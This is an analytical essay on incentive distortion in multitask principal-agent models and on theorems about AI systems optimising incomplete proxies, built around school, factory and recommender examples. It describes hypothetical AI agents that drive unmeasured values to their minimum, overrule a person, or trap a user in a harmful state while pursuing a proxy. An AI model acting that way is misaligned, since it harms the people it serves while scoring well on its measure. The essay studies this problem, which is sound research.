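The theory predicts distortion when the principal cannot see the unrewarded work, which can be hard to arrange in an experiment. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) found mixed results and small effects in earlier tests. They suggest that in most of these tests the employer could observe the unrewarded work even though the contract ignored it. An employee who expects to keep her job has reason to do such work well.

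Hong and colleagues ran an experiment in five factories in Fujian, China, where managers inspected quality only lightly and could not trace a defect to the person responsible. The 126 workers in the study made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. In some periods they could earn a bonus for quantity, worth about 40% of base pay. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

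Overall, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Workers normally paid a flat hourly wage produced 29.0% more, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Those who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each unit, produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also finds a significant trade-off between output and quality only among workers on flat pay.

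This pattern fits the theory, but the small change in quality among piece-rate workers doesn't imply that their quality was good, because in the model they had already shifted effort from quality to quantity before the experiment began. The defect figures are proportional increases, and a firm with very few defects might accept nearly twice as many in return for 29% more output. Hong and colleagues did not study whether the bonus was profitable.

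The best evidence that being observed matters comes from one of the same factories. Hossain and List had earlier offered workers there a bonus for quantity on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues cite a similar pattern among academics. When an economics journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they sent their reports sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, were just as good, but their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know, became slightly shorter.

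Holmström and Milgrom's example of paying teachers for test scores has also been tested directly. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, Andrabi and Brown (2022) randomly assigned 234 private schools in Pakistan to three kinds of contract. Teachers in the control group got a 5% raise. In the other two groups, raises ranged from 0 to 10%, based in one group on how much the teacher's pupils improved in tests and in the other on her manager's overall judgement of her work.

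Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. The gains also appeared on questions from outside tests and earlier years' material, which teachers had no reason to drill, so the pupils had learned something. But test-based pay also increased test preparation from 0.14 to 0.76 minutes in a 20-minute observation. Classes became slightly less centred on the pupils, and their atmosphere became more negative.

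Andrabi and Brown's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that test-based pay harmed pupils' wider development. On an overall index of social and emotional development, pupils under test-based pay scored 0.05 standard deviations below pupils whose teachers' pay depended on their managers' judgment, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The gap came from differences in pupils' love of learning and in whether they liked their school or wanted to leave it. The two schemes didn't differ detectably on inquisitiveness, the measure closest to the curiosity that critics feared test-based pay would harm. Test preparation increased more than fivefold but still took up less than 4% of class time.

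The schools that relied on managers' judgement got the same test gains without the extra test preparation. A manager who watches lessons can reward things that tests don't measure. The schools' success depended on the manager, and Andrabi and Brown could not rule out that the worst fifth of managers had no effect. Pupils' social and emotional development suffered where managers had set goals focused on test scores before the experiment began.

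*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found a larger effect on learning, with no sign of distortion or other adverse consequences, from bonuses for teachers in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. After two years, pupils in schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the control schools. They also did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and in subjects that earned no bonus.

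The multitask model is consistent with this result if d is negative or small. A child who reads better learns more science, and a teacher who prepares properly for one lesson may find the next one easier. The bonus may also have increased total effort without diverting much from other work, which would happen if the teachers had been doing much less than they comfortably could. But the model predicts neglect when d is positive and spillovers when it is negative, so it gives little guidance to a school that doesn't know d in advance.

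Another difficulty is that the researcher also has to choose a measure. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2026) studied government advisers to farmers across 131 tehsils, or subdistricts, of Punjab, Pakistan. The length of meetings, which Genicot and colleagues use as a proxy for their quality, rose under every performance-pay scheme, contrary to the usual worry about multitasking. But when pay depended on digital records of the advisers' activity, they mainly made more repeat visits to the same farmers, who may have needed them least. When supervisors awarded the bonuses, with light checks on the supervisors, advisers held more training sessions and reached more places.

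Paying workers for quantity can even improve quality. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) found this in laboratory and field experiments, reported in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*. Their explanation is that a worker who doesn't know how closely her employer is watching may see a piece rate as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring, and so take more care.

### What limits the loss, and for whom

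In both models an omission does limited harm, partly because the principal controls w. She can weaken the incentive when the measure is poor and remove it when the measure is worse than useless. Companies do this. Gibbons recounts that Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised, and that the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

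The other reason is that the agent weighs pay against effort. Even on a strong bonus, the teacher stops at 6 + w hours in one model and at wg in the other, because the pay for further work would not make up for the effort.

An artificial agent would not automatically share either limit. Suppose an AI system maximises the measure multiplied by w, with nothing subtracted for effort. The action that maximises a quantity also maximises a hundredth of it, so reducing w from 1 to 0.01 does not change what the system does. A weaker bonus restrains the teacher only because she weighs it against her tiredness. Computing and electricity cost money, but the principal pays for them, and these costs restrain the system only if its designer includes them in its objective.

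Designers can build in a substitute for the cost of effort. For example, when developers train a language model on human ratings, they commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. Increasing the penalty's weight has the same effect as lowering w. But designers have to add the penalty and choose its strength, whereas a cost of effort already limits every human employee.

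Setting the incentive to zero also affects a teacher and an AI system differently. The teacher on a fixed salary still works six hours and divides them as the school wishes. A system whose only objective is its reward is indifferent between all its actions when every reward is zero, so nothing in its objective favors the actions the principal wants. Language models are a partial exception because they learn to imitate human writing, including that of conscientious people, before any training on rewards. This may lead them to do something like the work the teacher does without an incentive, though economists' models offer no way to tell how much.

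The mechanics at Sears wanted money, and selling unnecessary repairs earned them nothing extra once the commission was gone. Training, however, can change what an AI system pursues, and the change can remain after the rewards stop. In that respect the system is more like a teacher who has come to care only about exam results for their own sake, and cancelling her bonus would not change that. The principal can still retrain the system or decline to use it, but she first has to notice that the measure leaves something out. The formula for the best rate assumes that she knows f, including the value of what is left out.

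Observation is the limit that might carry over best to AI systems. The Chinese factory workers let quality slip when nobody could trace defects to them, and a developer can record everything an AI system does. But the Pakistani managers judged lessons as well as recording them, and a principal who could reliably judge every attribute of a system's work could reward them all and would not need an incomplete proxy.

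An artificial agent faces the same scarcity that causes the distortion. Its time, computing power and budget are finite, so whatever it spends on one attribute it cannot spend on another. If its budget is fixed and its proxy omits curiosity, it will spend nothing on curiosity, as the teacher does with even the smallest bonus. If its budget grows, or if it can convert things the principal already has into more of what the proxy measures, it will not get tired and stop.

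## Omitted attributes and limited resources: how true utility can fall without bound

In the multitask model, fatigue limits the teacher's effort, and the school can reduce her bonus after seeing its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent with neither limit. It keeps improving its proxy until its limited resources allow no further improvement.

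*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) relates this model to Holmström and Milgrom's theory. Hiding an attribute from the agent is an extreme case of a task that is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell attributes the resulting harm to an incomplete objective combined with shared resources.

He also describes simulations that show why omissions deserve separate treatment. In them, a robot learns a person's preferences from her orders and overrules her when it expects to do better. If its model of her preferences includes irrelevant features, it learns slowly but ends up helping her. If the model lacks features she cares about, the robot keeps overruling her wrongly no matter how much it observes, and she can end up worse off than with a robot that always obeys.

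### Attributes, floors and a resource constraint

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an outcome is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal values. True utility, U, depends on all L attributes. The proxy depends on only J of them, where 1 ≤ J < L, and omits the other L − J. True utility is strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better if the rest stay the same. The proxy is strictly increasing in the J attributes it includes. Both functions are continuous, so neither changes abruptly when the attributes change slightly.

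Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The agent must also satisfy a resource constraint, C ≤ 0, where C is the resources an outcome uses minus the resources available. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so raising any attribute uses resources and lowering any attribute frees some.

That last assumption excludes some ordinary cases from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. For example, if discussion makes drill easier, a teacher who cut all discussion could do less drill, so she would keep some discussion even if she cared only about test scores.

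The agent starts from the status quo and moves continuously through outcomes within its reach. It can take any route at any speed, as long as the proxy's value eventually gets as close as possible to the highest it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent works, so their theorems hold for every such route, including wasteful ones.

### Twenty hours of lessons

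Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simple example with two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

In the school example, x could be test skills and y curiosity. Suppose there are 20 hours of lessons a week, and keeping test skills at level x takes 2^x of those hours and keeping curiosity at level y takes 2^y, so each level takes twice as long to maintain as the one below it. A negative y represents pupils who have come to dislike learning.

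At the status quo, (3, 3), the school spends eight hours on each attribute and leaves four hours unused, and true utility is 6. The school would do best to spend ten hours on each, which would raise both attributes to 3.32 and true utility to 6.64.

The agent cares only about x. Suppose it uses the unused time first. Increasing drill to 12 hours raises x to 3.58 and true utility to 6.58, close to the best possible. The agent then takes time from curiosity. When drill takes 16 hours and curiosity gets 4, x is 4, y is 2 and true utility is back to 6. Beyond that point the school would have been better off without the agent, but x can still rise, so the agent continues until y reaches its floor.

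How badly this ends depends on the floor:

| Floor of y | Weekly time left for curiosity | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 1 hour | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 3.5 seconds | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | almost none | 4.32 | −95.68 |

With the floor at −10 instead of 0, the agent can take almost all of the last hour from curiosity. That hour raises x by only 0.07, while the school loses ten points of y. The agent accepts this trade because the proxy gives y no weight, and it would refuse if y had any reasonable weight.

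The loss is so large because each halving of the time for curiosity lowers true utility by one point, and the agent can keep halving the time without reaching zero. Real pupils would hardly notice the difference between four seconds of discussion a week and two, so the numbers at very low floors are not a forecast about schools. The formula is still useful for showing how the theorems work.

### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

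Theorem 1 generalises what happened to y. For any proxy of this kind, if the agent's path converges to an outcome, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there.

To prove this, suppose the path settled at an outcome where some omitted attribute was still above its floor. The agent could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. This would free some resources, because C is strictly increasing, and the agent could use them to increase an attribute that the proxy does include, which would raise the proxy. So the original outcome did not maximise the proxy, and an agent that keeps improving the proxy would not have settled there.

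The same argument applies however many attributes the proxy includes. If the principal values a hundred attributes and the proxy leaves out one, that one falls to its minimum. Neth quotes an earlier informal version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system optimising some of the relevant variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, this always happens.

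The proof doesn't involve true utility, so Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that the principal is worse off. With the floor at 2, the school ends exactly where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome may even be optimal.

The proof also requires the proxy to ignore the attribute completely. An agent that maximised 100x + y would leave about 12 minutes a week for curiosity, and true utility would be 1.97 however far the floor lay below that point. So even a weight one hundredth of the correct size limits the loss in this example. But true utility can still fall very low if the weight is small enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently from the principal. It proves that when the agent's reach is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst of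 the outcomes where the agent cannot raise one attribute without lowering another.

### How far true utility can fall

Theorem 2 applies when U and C satisfy a condition called compactness, explained below. For any utility level u, however low, any proxy, and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a number B such that if that attribute's floor is below B, maximising the proxy leaves true utility no higher than u.

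A lower target u needs a lower floor B. In the school example, B is −4.32 if u is 0 and about −104.32 if u is −100.

The order of these choices matters. We choose the target first, then a floor low enough for true utility to fall below it. No single floor in the example takes true utility below every target. With the floor at −10, true utility falls to −5.68 and no further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell sometimes describe the result more loosely. They write in their introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the principal arbitrarily worse off, without mentioning the floor. Their theorem compares agents in worlds with lower and lower floors, and in the example each of these agents does limited damage.

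If curiosity had no floor, a single agent could lower true utility without bound. It would keep moving x closer to 4.322, the level that all 20 hours would support, without ever reaching it, and curiosity would fall without bound as it did so. x would rise by less than 0.08 above the 4.25 that it reaches with the floor at 0.

### What compactness means

The compactness condition requires that, for every u, the set of outcomes that satisfy the resource constraint (ignoring the floors) and give the principal at least u is compact. Since U and C are continuous, this is equivalent to the set being bounded, so no attribute can be arbitrarily high or low within it. An agent that keeps moving away from the status quo in one direction must eventually reach outcomes that violate the resource constraint or give the principal less than u.

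In the school example, neither attribute can exceed 4.32, because that would take more than 20 hours. If true utility, x + y, is at least 0, neither attribute can be below −4.32 either. The same reasoning works for any other minimum utility u, so the condition holds.

Neth also gives an example in which it fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up one unit of x for one unit of y raises true utility by 1. An agent can repeat this exchange forever without breaking the constraint or making the outcome undesirable, so the set is unbounded. If the proxy is y, maximising it is what the principal wants.

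But this doesn't make every proxy safe. If the proxy in the same example is x, the agent gives up y to gain x. With the floor of y at −10, x ends at 15 and true utility at −5, and lowering the floor reduces true utility without limit. A particular proxy can therefore do unlimited harm even without compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is necessary and sufficient for every incomplete proxy to do so as the floors fall. When the condition fails, the principal still has to choose a proxy that includes the right attributes.

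### The proof in outline

Given a target u and an omitted attribute, let B be the attribute's lowest value among feasible outcomes with true utility of at least u. This minimum exists by compactness. Suppose the attribute's floor is lower than B.

Some of these outcomes may violate the floors of other attributes, so we discard those. If none remain, every outcome the agent can reach is worse than u, and the proof is finished. Otherwise, one of the remaining outcomes has the highest proxy value, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a nonempty compact set.

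At that outcome the omitted attribute is at B or above, so it is above its floor. The agent can therefore make the exchange from the proof of Theorem 1, lowering the omitted attribute a little and raising one that the proxy includes. The result has a higher proxy value than any reachable outcome that gives the principal at least u, so it gives her less than u. Every other reachable outcome that scores at least as high on the proxy also gives her less than u, and the agent's path leads to such outcomes.

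When u is 0 in the school example, the highest attainable x is 4.318, where y is −4.318. If the floor is at −5, the agent can raise x to 4.320, a gain of less than 0.002, but doing so takes it out of the set and leaves true utility at −0.68.

The value of an agent's proxy might also keep fluctuating without settling near its maximum. In this case, the definition of a costly proxy guarantees only that true utility keeps returning to u or lower, though it may recover in between.

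This proof gives the same B for every proxy that omits the attribute. So if the floor of curiosity is low enough, a principal who knows that nobody can measure curiosity cannot protect herself by choosing more carefully among the attributes she can measure.

In a published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 paper at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), a referee restates Theorem 2 as the near-truism that moving arbitrarily far must lower utility arbitrarily, unless it is possible to move that far without lowering it that much. The referee also observes that the result depends heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. This is fair, since each step of the proof follows quickly from them. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a principal has to check how far an omitted attribute can fall and whether its decline keeps freeing resources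 for the proxy.

Compactness also requires that true utility have no lower limit, which Neth considers implausible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a later paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), proves a result about catastrophe without that requirement.

### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check directly when there are many attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler test based on what they call the sensitivity of an attribute. It is the rate at which true utility rises with the attribute, divided by the rate at which resource use rises with it:

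sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the level of the attribute. In other words, sensitivity is the utility that the principal gains from spending a little more of the resource on that attribute.

In the school example, the resource is lesson time, and the sensitivity of x is 1/(2^x ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69. At the status quo, an extra hour on either attribute adds about 0.18 points, at the initial rate. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the time an attribute gets, so it doubles whenever that time halves.

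If two attributes have different sensitivities, the principal gains when time moves from the less sensitive one to the more sensitive one. At her best outcome in this example, both attributes get ten hours and their sensitivities are equal. The agent does the opposite and moves time from curiosity to drill. When curiosity has one hour left, time is worth 19 times as much there as in drill. At a floor of −10, it is worth about 20,000 times as much, and an agent with a lower floor would still move more of it to drill.

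Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these three conditions together are enough for compactness:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute rises, and approaches zero as the attribute becomes very large.
- U and C are additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- Raising an attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource, however low the attribute already is.

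The first condition describes diminishing returns. It can hold because utility rises more slowly at higher levels, because each further unit uses more resources, or both. In the school example, every point adds the same utility, so the diminishing returns come entirely from the increasing resources needed to gain each further point.

To see why the conditions work, suppose an agent keeps moving resources from one attribute to another. The growing attribute's sensitivity approaches zero, so each added unit of the resource raises true utility by almost nothing. The shrinking attribute's sensitivity never falls, so each unit removed lowers true utility by at least as much as the one before, and eventually the losses exceed the gains. The third condition makes the losses add up without limit, because each one-point fall in the attribute frees at least a fixed amount of the resource, and losing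 each unit of that resource lowers true utility by more than a fixed amount.

The second condition is restrictive because, if U is a sum of separate terms, the value of one more point of curiosity cannot depend on how well the pupils can read. The true utility in the multitask example, √(a₁a₂), is not such a sum, because an hour of discussion is worth more when the teacher also spends time on drill.

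The school example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Lowering y from 3 to 2 frees four hours of lessons, whereas lowering it from −10 to −11 frees less than two seconds. The direct check showed that compactness still holds, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The third condition describes a different way for true utility to fall. In the school example, the agent can free only 20 hours in total, and the unlimited loss comes from how much the school values the last moments of discussion. If the constraint were instead x + y + 2^x + 2^y ≤ 26, all three conditions would hold. Each lost point of y would free at least one unit of the resource, however low y already was, so the agent could keep converting y into x indefinitely. With the floor at −10, x would reach 4.96, compared with 4.37 at a floor of 0. The agent gets more x for the y it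 destroys, but true utility still falls to about −5.

### The content-recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends videos, articles or posts. The designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. They represent the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100.

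The designer can measure advertising revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort. Diversity is hard to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The system starts from a random or chronological ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. This happens for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

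If the omitted attributes settle at zero, the fall in true utility is easy to calculate. The best outcome sets all four attributes to 5, for a true utility of 20. An agent that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality sets each of those to 7.07 and leaves the others at zero, for a true utility of 14.1. If the status quo was 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement quality and 6 for each of the others, its true utility was 18, so the designer loses 3.9. This is proxy failure, although the system still delivers 71% of the best possible true utility.

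A proxy with one attribute would yield 10, and a proxy with three would yield 17.3. The proxy achieves a share √(J/L) of the best outcome, which is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and true utility. In the incentive model the share was the squared cosine, because a principal with a worse measure also chose a weaker bonus and got less effort, whereas the recommender always uses all of its resources. In both models, each attribute the designer adds to the proxy reduces the loss, and even a poor proxy yields some value.

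Theorem 2 does not apply to this example when attributes can be negative, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that utility eventually falls below its starting value in all cases "because this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2". The theorem requires C to be strictly increasing, so that lowering an attribute always frees resources. But the square of −3 is 9, so lowering diversity from 0 to −3 uses nine units of the resource. An agent that maximises revenue and engagement quality will therefore leave diversity at zero, even if its floor is at −100. Theorem 1 also fails here, because diversity ends far above its floor.

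No agent could make true utility fall without limit under this constraint either. The lowest total that satisfies it is −20, with all four attributes at −5, and maximising the proxy doesn't lead there. If the floors are all at zero, C is strictly increasing over all the states the agent can reach, and diversity and well-being end at zero, as Theorem 1 predicts. The curves in the plots can fall below their starting value for this reason alone, as the figures of 18 and 14.1 show. But this loss is limited, so it doesn't illustrate the unlimited loss in Theorem 2.

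Making C strictly increasing would not be enough to repair the example. Suppose a negative attribute frees resources equal to its square, so diversity at −3 adds nine units to the budget. If the floors of diversity and well-being are both at −10, the agent raises revenue and engagement quality to 12.2 each, and true utility is 4.5. If both floors are at −100, true utility is 0.5. True utility approaches zero as the two floors fall together, but never becomes negative.

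The loss stays limited because of how sensitivity changes under this constraint. The further diversity falls below zero, the more of the resource each lost point frees, so the designer loses less and less true utility for each unit the agent gains. The first condition requires the opposite. Compactness fails too, because outcomes with positive true utility extend without limit.

A constraint on the sum 2^A + 2^B + 2^C + 2^D, where the letters stand for the four attributes, would produce the unlimited loss that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. For a real recommender, the choice between this constraint and a sum of squares depends on whether harming a community keeps raising revenue, and how quickly the gains shrink. Hadfield-Menell notes that critics have accused recommenders of promoting polarising, addictive and extremist content. If such content earns more than harmless content, the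 system can gain by pushing well-being below zero, and a sum of squares is the wrong constraint. It would still be unclear how low well-being can go before further harm stops being profitable.

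## When an incomplete proxy is worse than doing nothing

An omitted attribute can fall to its floor without leaving the principal worse off than before. Neth therefore sets out the case against incomplete proxies as an argument with two premises:

1. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor.
2. It is bad for every omitted attribute to be at its floor.
3. So maximising the proxy is bad.

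Theorem 1 establishes premise 1 wherever the theorem's assumptions hold. Premise 2 needs separate support, and it is ambiguous because "bad" could mean worse than the best possible outcome or worse than the status quo. Only an outcome worse than the status quo counts as proxy failure.

### Two objections to compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on compactness to show that the outcome is bad. Neth objects that compactness is not enough to show this, because real floors may not be low. In the school example, if the floor of curiosity is 0, the agent leaves true utility at 4.25, so a school that starts at (2, 2) is 0.25 better off with the agent than without it. Compactness still holds in this case, because its definition ignores the floors.

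Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true utility with a lower limit. If true utility can never fall below some level m, then every outcome that satisfies the resource constraint is worth at least m, and an agent can lower attributes forever without leaving that set, so the set isn't compact. But a principal whose possible losses are limited can still end up below the status quo. Neth's example converts x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), without changing the ranking of outcomes. The true utility of a school that starts at (3, 3) still falls from 0.998 to 0.986 if the floor is at 0, and to 0.003 if the floor is at −10.

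In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for a true utility that lies between −1 and 1. They calculate a minimum amount of information that a designer must convey about her preferences. If she conveys less, an agent that knows its environment and maximises the resulting proxy will fall short of a safety threshold that an agent acting in complete ignorance could meet. The minimum grows as good outcomes become rarer and as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes are achievable.

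Whether that minimum is out of reach depends on the formula's inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the term for how well an arbitrary goal would do is 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues' argument works only if good outcomes are far rarer than this. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which makes preferences unusually hard to convey. They relax this assumption only by allowing known groups of outcomes with equal value.

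### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every outcome that maximises true utility leaves at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome.

Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor in the status quo, and every reachable outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than the status quo. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies proxy failure.

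Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest achievable true utility minus the true utility that results from maximising the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the status quo minus that same result. With the floor of curiosity at 0, the school's losses are:

| Status quo | True utility before | True utility after | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
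|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6.00 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4.00 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Minimal Balance holds in both rows, because curiosity is 3.32 in the best outcome. Actual Balance holds only for the school that starts at (3, 3). With curiosity at its floor, no outcome is worth more than 4.25. The same agent with the same proxy therefore harms the school that was doing well, whose starting state was worth 6, and helps the one that was doing badly, whose starting state was worth 4.

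Neth uses ideal proxy loss to decide how much utility it is worth giving up to discover and maximise true utility instead of the proxy. On this reasoning, either school should give up as much as 2.40. But the school at (3, 3) does better by doing nothing than by maximising the proxy, and its status quo is only 0.64 below the best outcome, so it should give up no more than 0.64. The figure of 2.40 is right only for the school at (2, 2), where maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing.

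Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The best settlement would presumably leave something for the parties the proxy doesn't represent. This is only a heuristic, and Neth gives a counterexample. In the school's terms, suppose it took eight hours a week just to keep curiosity at its floor, and test skills counted twice as much as curiosity. The school itself would then want curiosity at its floor, and an agent that cared only about test skills would deliver the best outcome.

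The argument for Actual Balance is that the status quo is usually somewhat well-rounded, and that things are often the way they are for a reason. This seems plausible for a school that works tolerably well, but less so for a principal who turns to an agent because things are already going badly.

Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the school also values writing, which takes up lesson time like the other two attributes, and the proxy is still test skills alone. From a status quo of 2 on each attribute, optimizing the proxy lowers true utility from 6 to 4.17. Yet Actual Balance does not hold, because a school with only curiosity or only writing at its floor could still reach 6.50. For proxy failure, it is enough that every outcome with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the status quo.

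### When the measured attribute depends on the omitted one

Under Premise 1, the agent can always trade omitted attributes for measured ones. Suppose instead that pupils learn the tested skills only if they are curious enough, so that x can never exceed y + 1. Everything else stays the same, and the agent still cares only about x.

The agent would now do worse by its own standard if it cut curiosity to its floor, because x could then be no higher than 1. It does best with x one point above y. It spends 13 hours and 20 minutes a week on drill and the other 6 hours and 40 minutes on curiosity, which gives an x of 3.74 and a y of 2.74. True utility is 6.47 and the best possible is 6.64, so the ideal proxy loss is only 0.17. A school that starts at (3, 3) gains 0.47. Lowering the floor of curiosity to −100 would not change these results.

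Actual Balance holds in this example by a wide margin, since no outcome with curiosity at 0 is worth more than 1. Premise 2 is therefore true, but the conclusion is false because the agent never lowers curiosity to its minimum. Theorem 1 does not apply because lowering curiosity no longer always frees resources that can raise test skills.

How well this protects the school depends on how closely the two attributes are linked. If x can exceed y by at most two points, the agent goes to (4, 2) and true utility is back at 6. If the limit is three points, true utility falls to 5.30, which is proxy failure again. The agent keeps only as much curiosity as test skills require, and it would give up even that if it found another way to teach them. The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh also raised scores in subjects that earned no bonus, which suggests that real attributes sometimes support each other like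 this. But anything the school values that does nothing for test scores would have no such protection.

### What the NeurIPS referees doubted

The referees of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper also questioned other assumptions. One called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption". Another listed the requirement that true utility be continuous and strictly increasing among the paper's "unjustified assumptions".

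Neth's version of the argument avoids both complaints. Additive separability matters only for a simple test of compactness, which Neth doesn't use. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use true utility, so true utility doesn't have to increase with every attribute. Neth points out that the theorem also covers a school that cares only about curiosity but rewards test scores because the two usually go together. The school's agent would still reduce curiosity to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy would disappear.

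Another referee doubted that a single unchanging function of a list of numbers could represent human preferences, which are often only partial rankings. Neth's conditions need much less than such a function. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how outcomes rank, even if the ranking is partial. Compactness requires more than a ranking, because converting true utility to a scale from 0 to 1 makes the condition fail without changing the ranking. None of these conditions allows for preferences that change while the agent is working.

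The same referee objected that the model assumes an agent with general abilities, which no AI system had in 2020. The objection is much weaker now that AI systems do a far wider range of work. It was never decisive, because the agent doesn't need to be general. If it can push an attribute only part of the way down, the lowest level it can reach acts as the floor, so limited abilities limit the harm in the same way a high floor does.

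This referee and the one who criticised additive separability both raised their scores after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell promised, in their response, a simpler model and a framing closer to present-day problems.

### Wrong weights on the right attributes

A proxy can include every attribute and still give some of them the wrong weight. In the original school example, without the link between curiosity and test skills, an agent that maximises 2x + y also spends 13 hours and 20 minutes of the week on drill and 6 hours and 40 minutes on curiosity, so true utility is again 6.47. If the weight on x is only 10% too high, true utility is about 0.003 below its maximum. It falls below the status quo of 6 only if the weight is more than four times its correct value.

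Small errors do little harm here because of diminishing returns. When both attributes get about ten hours, moving a few minutes from one to the other hardly changes true utility.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which studies how well a learner can recover a person's priorities, gives a more general bound. If the errors in the learned weights total at most ε, the resulting decisions lose at most 2ε of true utility. Bounds of this kind require attributes with a limited range. When true utility is a weighted sum, the loss is at most the total error in the weights times the largest difference between two available outcomes on any single attribute.

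Omitting an attribute is an extreme case of weighting it wrongly, because its weight becomes zero. With a floor of 0, neither attribute in the school example can vary by more than about 4.3 points, so leaving out curiosity cannot cause a larger loss than that. If curiosity can fall to −100, the same formula allows a loss of more than 100 points.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an abstract example to show that even a modest error in a weight can produce the worst possible outcome. In a concrete version, a traveller values a day at a resort at 20 points, a day on the train there at −1 and a day at home at 0. After each day at the resort, she returns home and waits 100 days on average before she can board the train again. Going to the resort whenever she can gives her 19 points every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

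Suppose her assistant has noticed how keen she is to board the train, and values a day on it at +1. Staying on the train then earns 1 point a day, while travelling on to the resort earns only 21 points every 102 days. The assistant therefore keeps her on the train forever, where each day has a true value of −1.

The assistant has mistaken a means for an end. Its error of 2 points is large compared with the 0.19 points a day that the traveller could actually gain, though small compared with the 20 points for the resort. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices leads to this confusion of means and ends when people choose partly for what comes later. They expect problems where highly rewarding situations are rare, and where an agent can stay in the unpleasant situations that lead to them.

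### Random error in the measure

Suppose a school chooses among many lesson plans by their scores, and each score is the plan's true value plus a random error. Some plans score well by luck, so the true value of the chosen plans is, on average, lower than their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as one of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. This mechanism seems the easiest of the four to handle, because the school can use statistics to work out how much to discount a high score.

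The effect of very strong selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed error distribution, such as the normal distribution, they become rarer at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rarer more slowly than that, so enormous errors occasionally occur.

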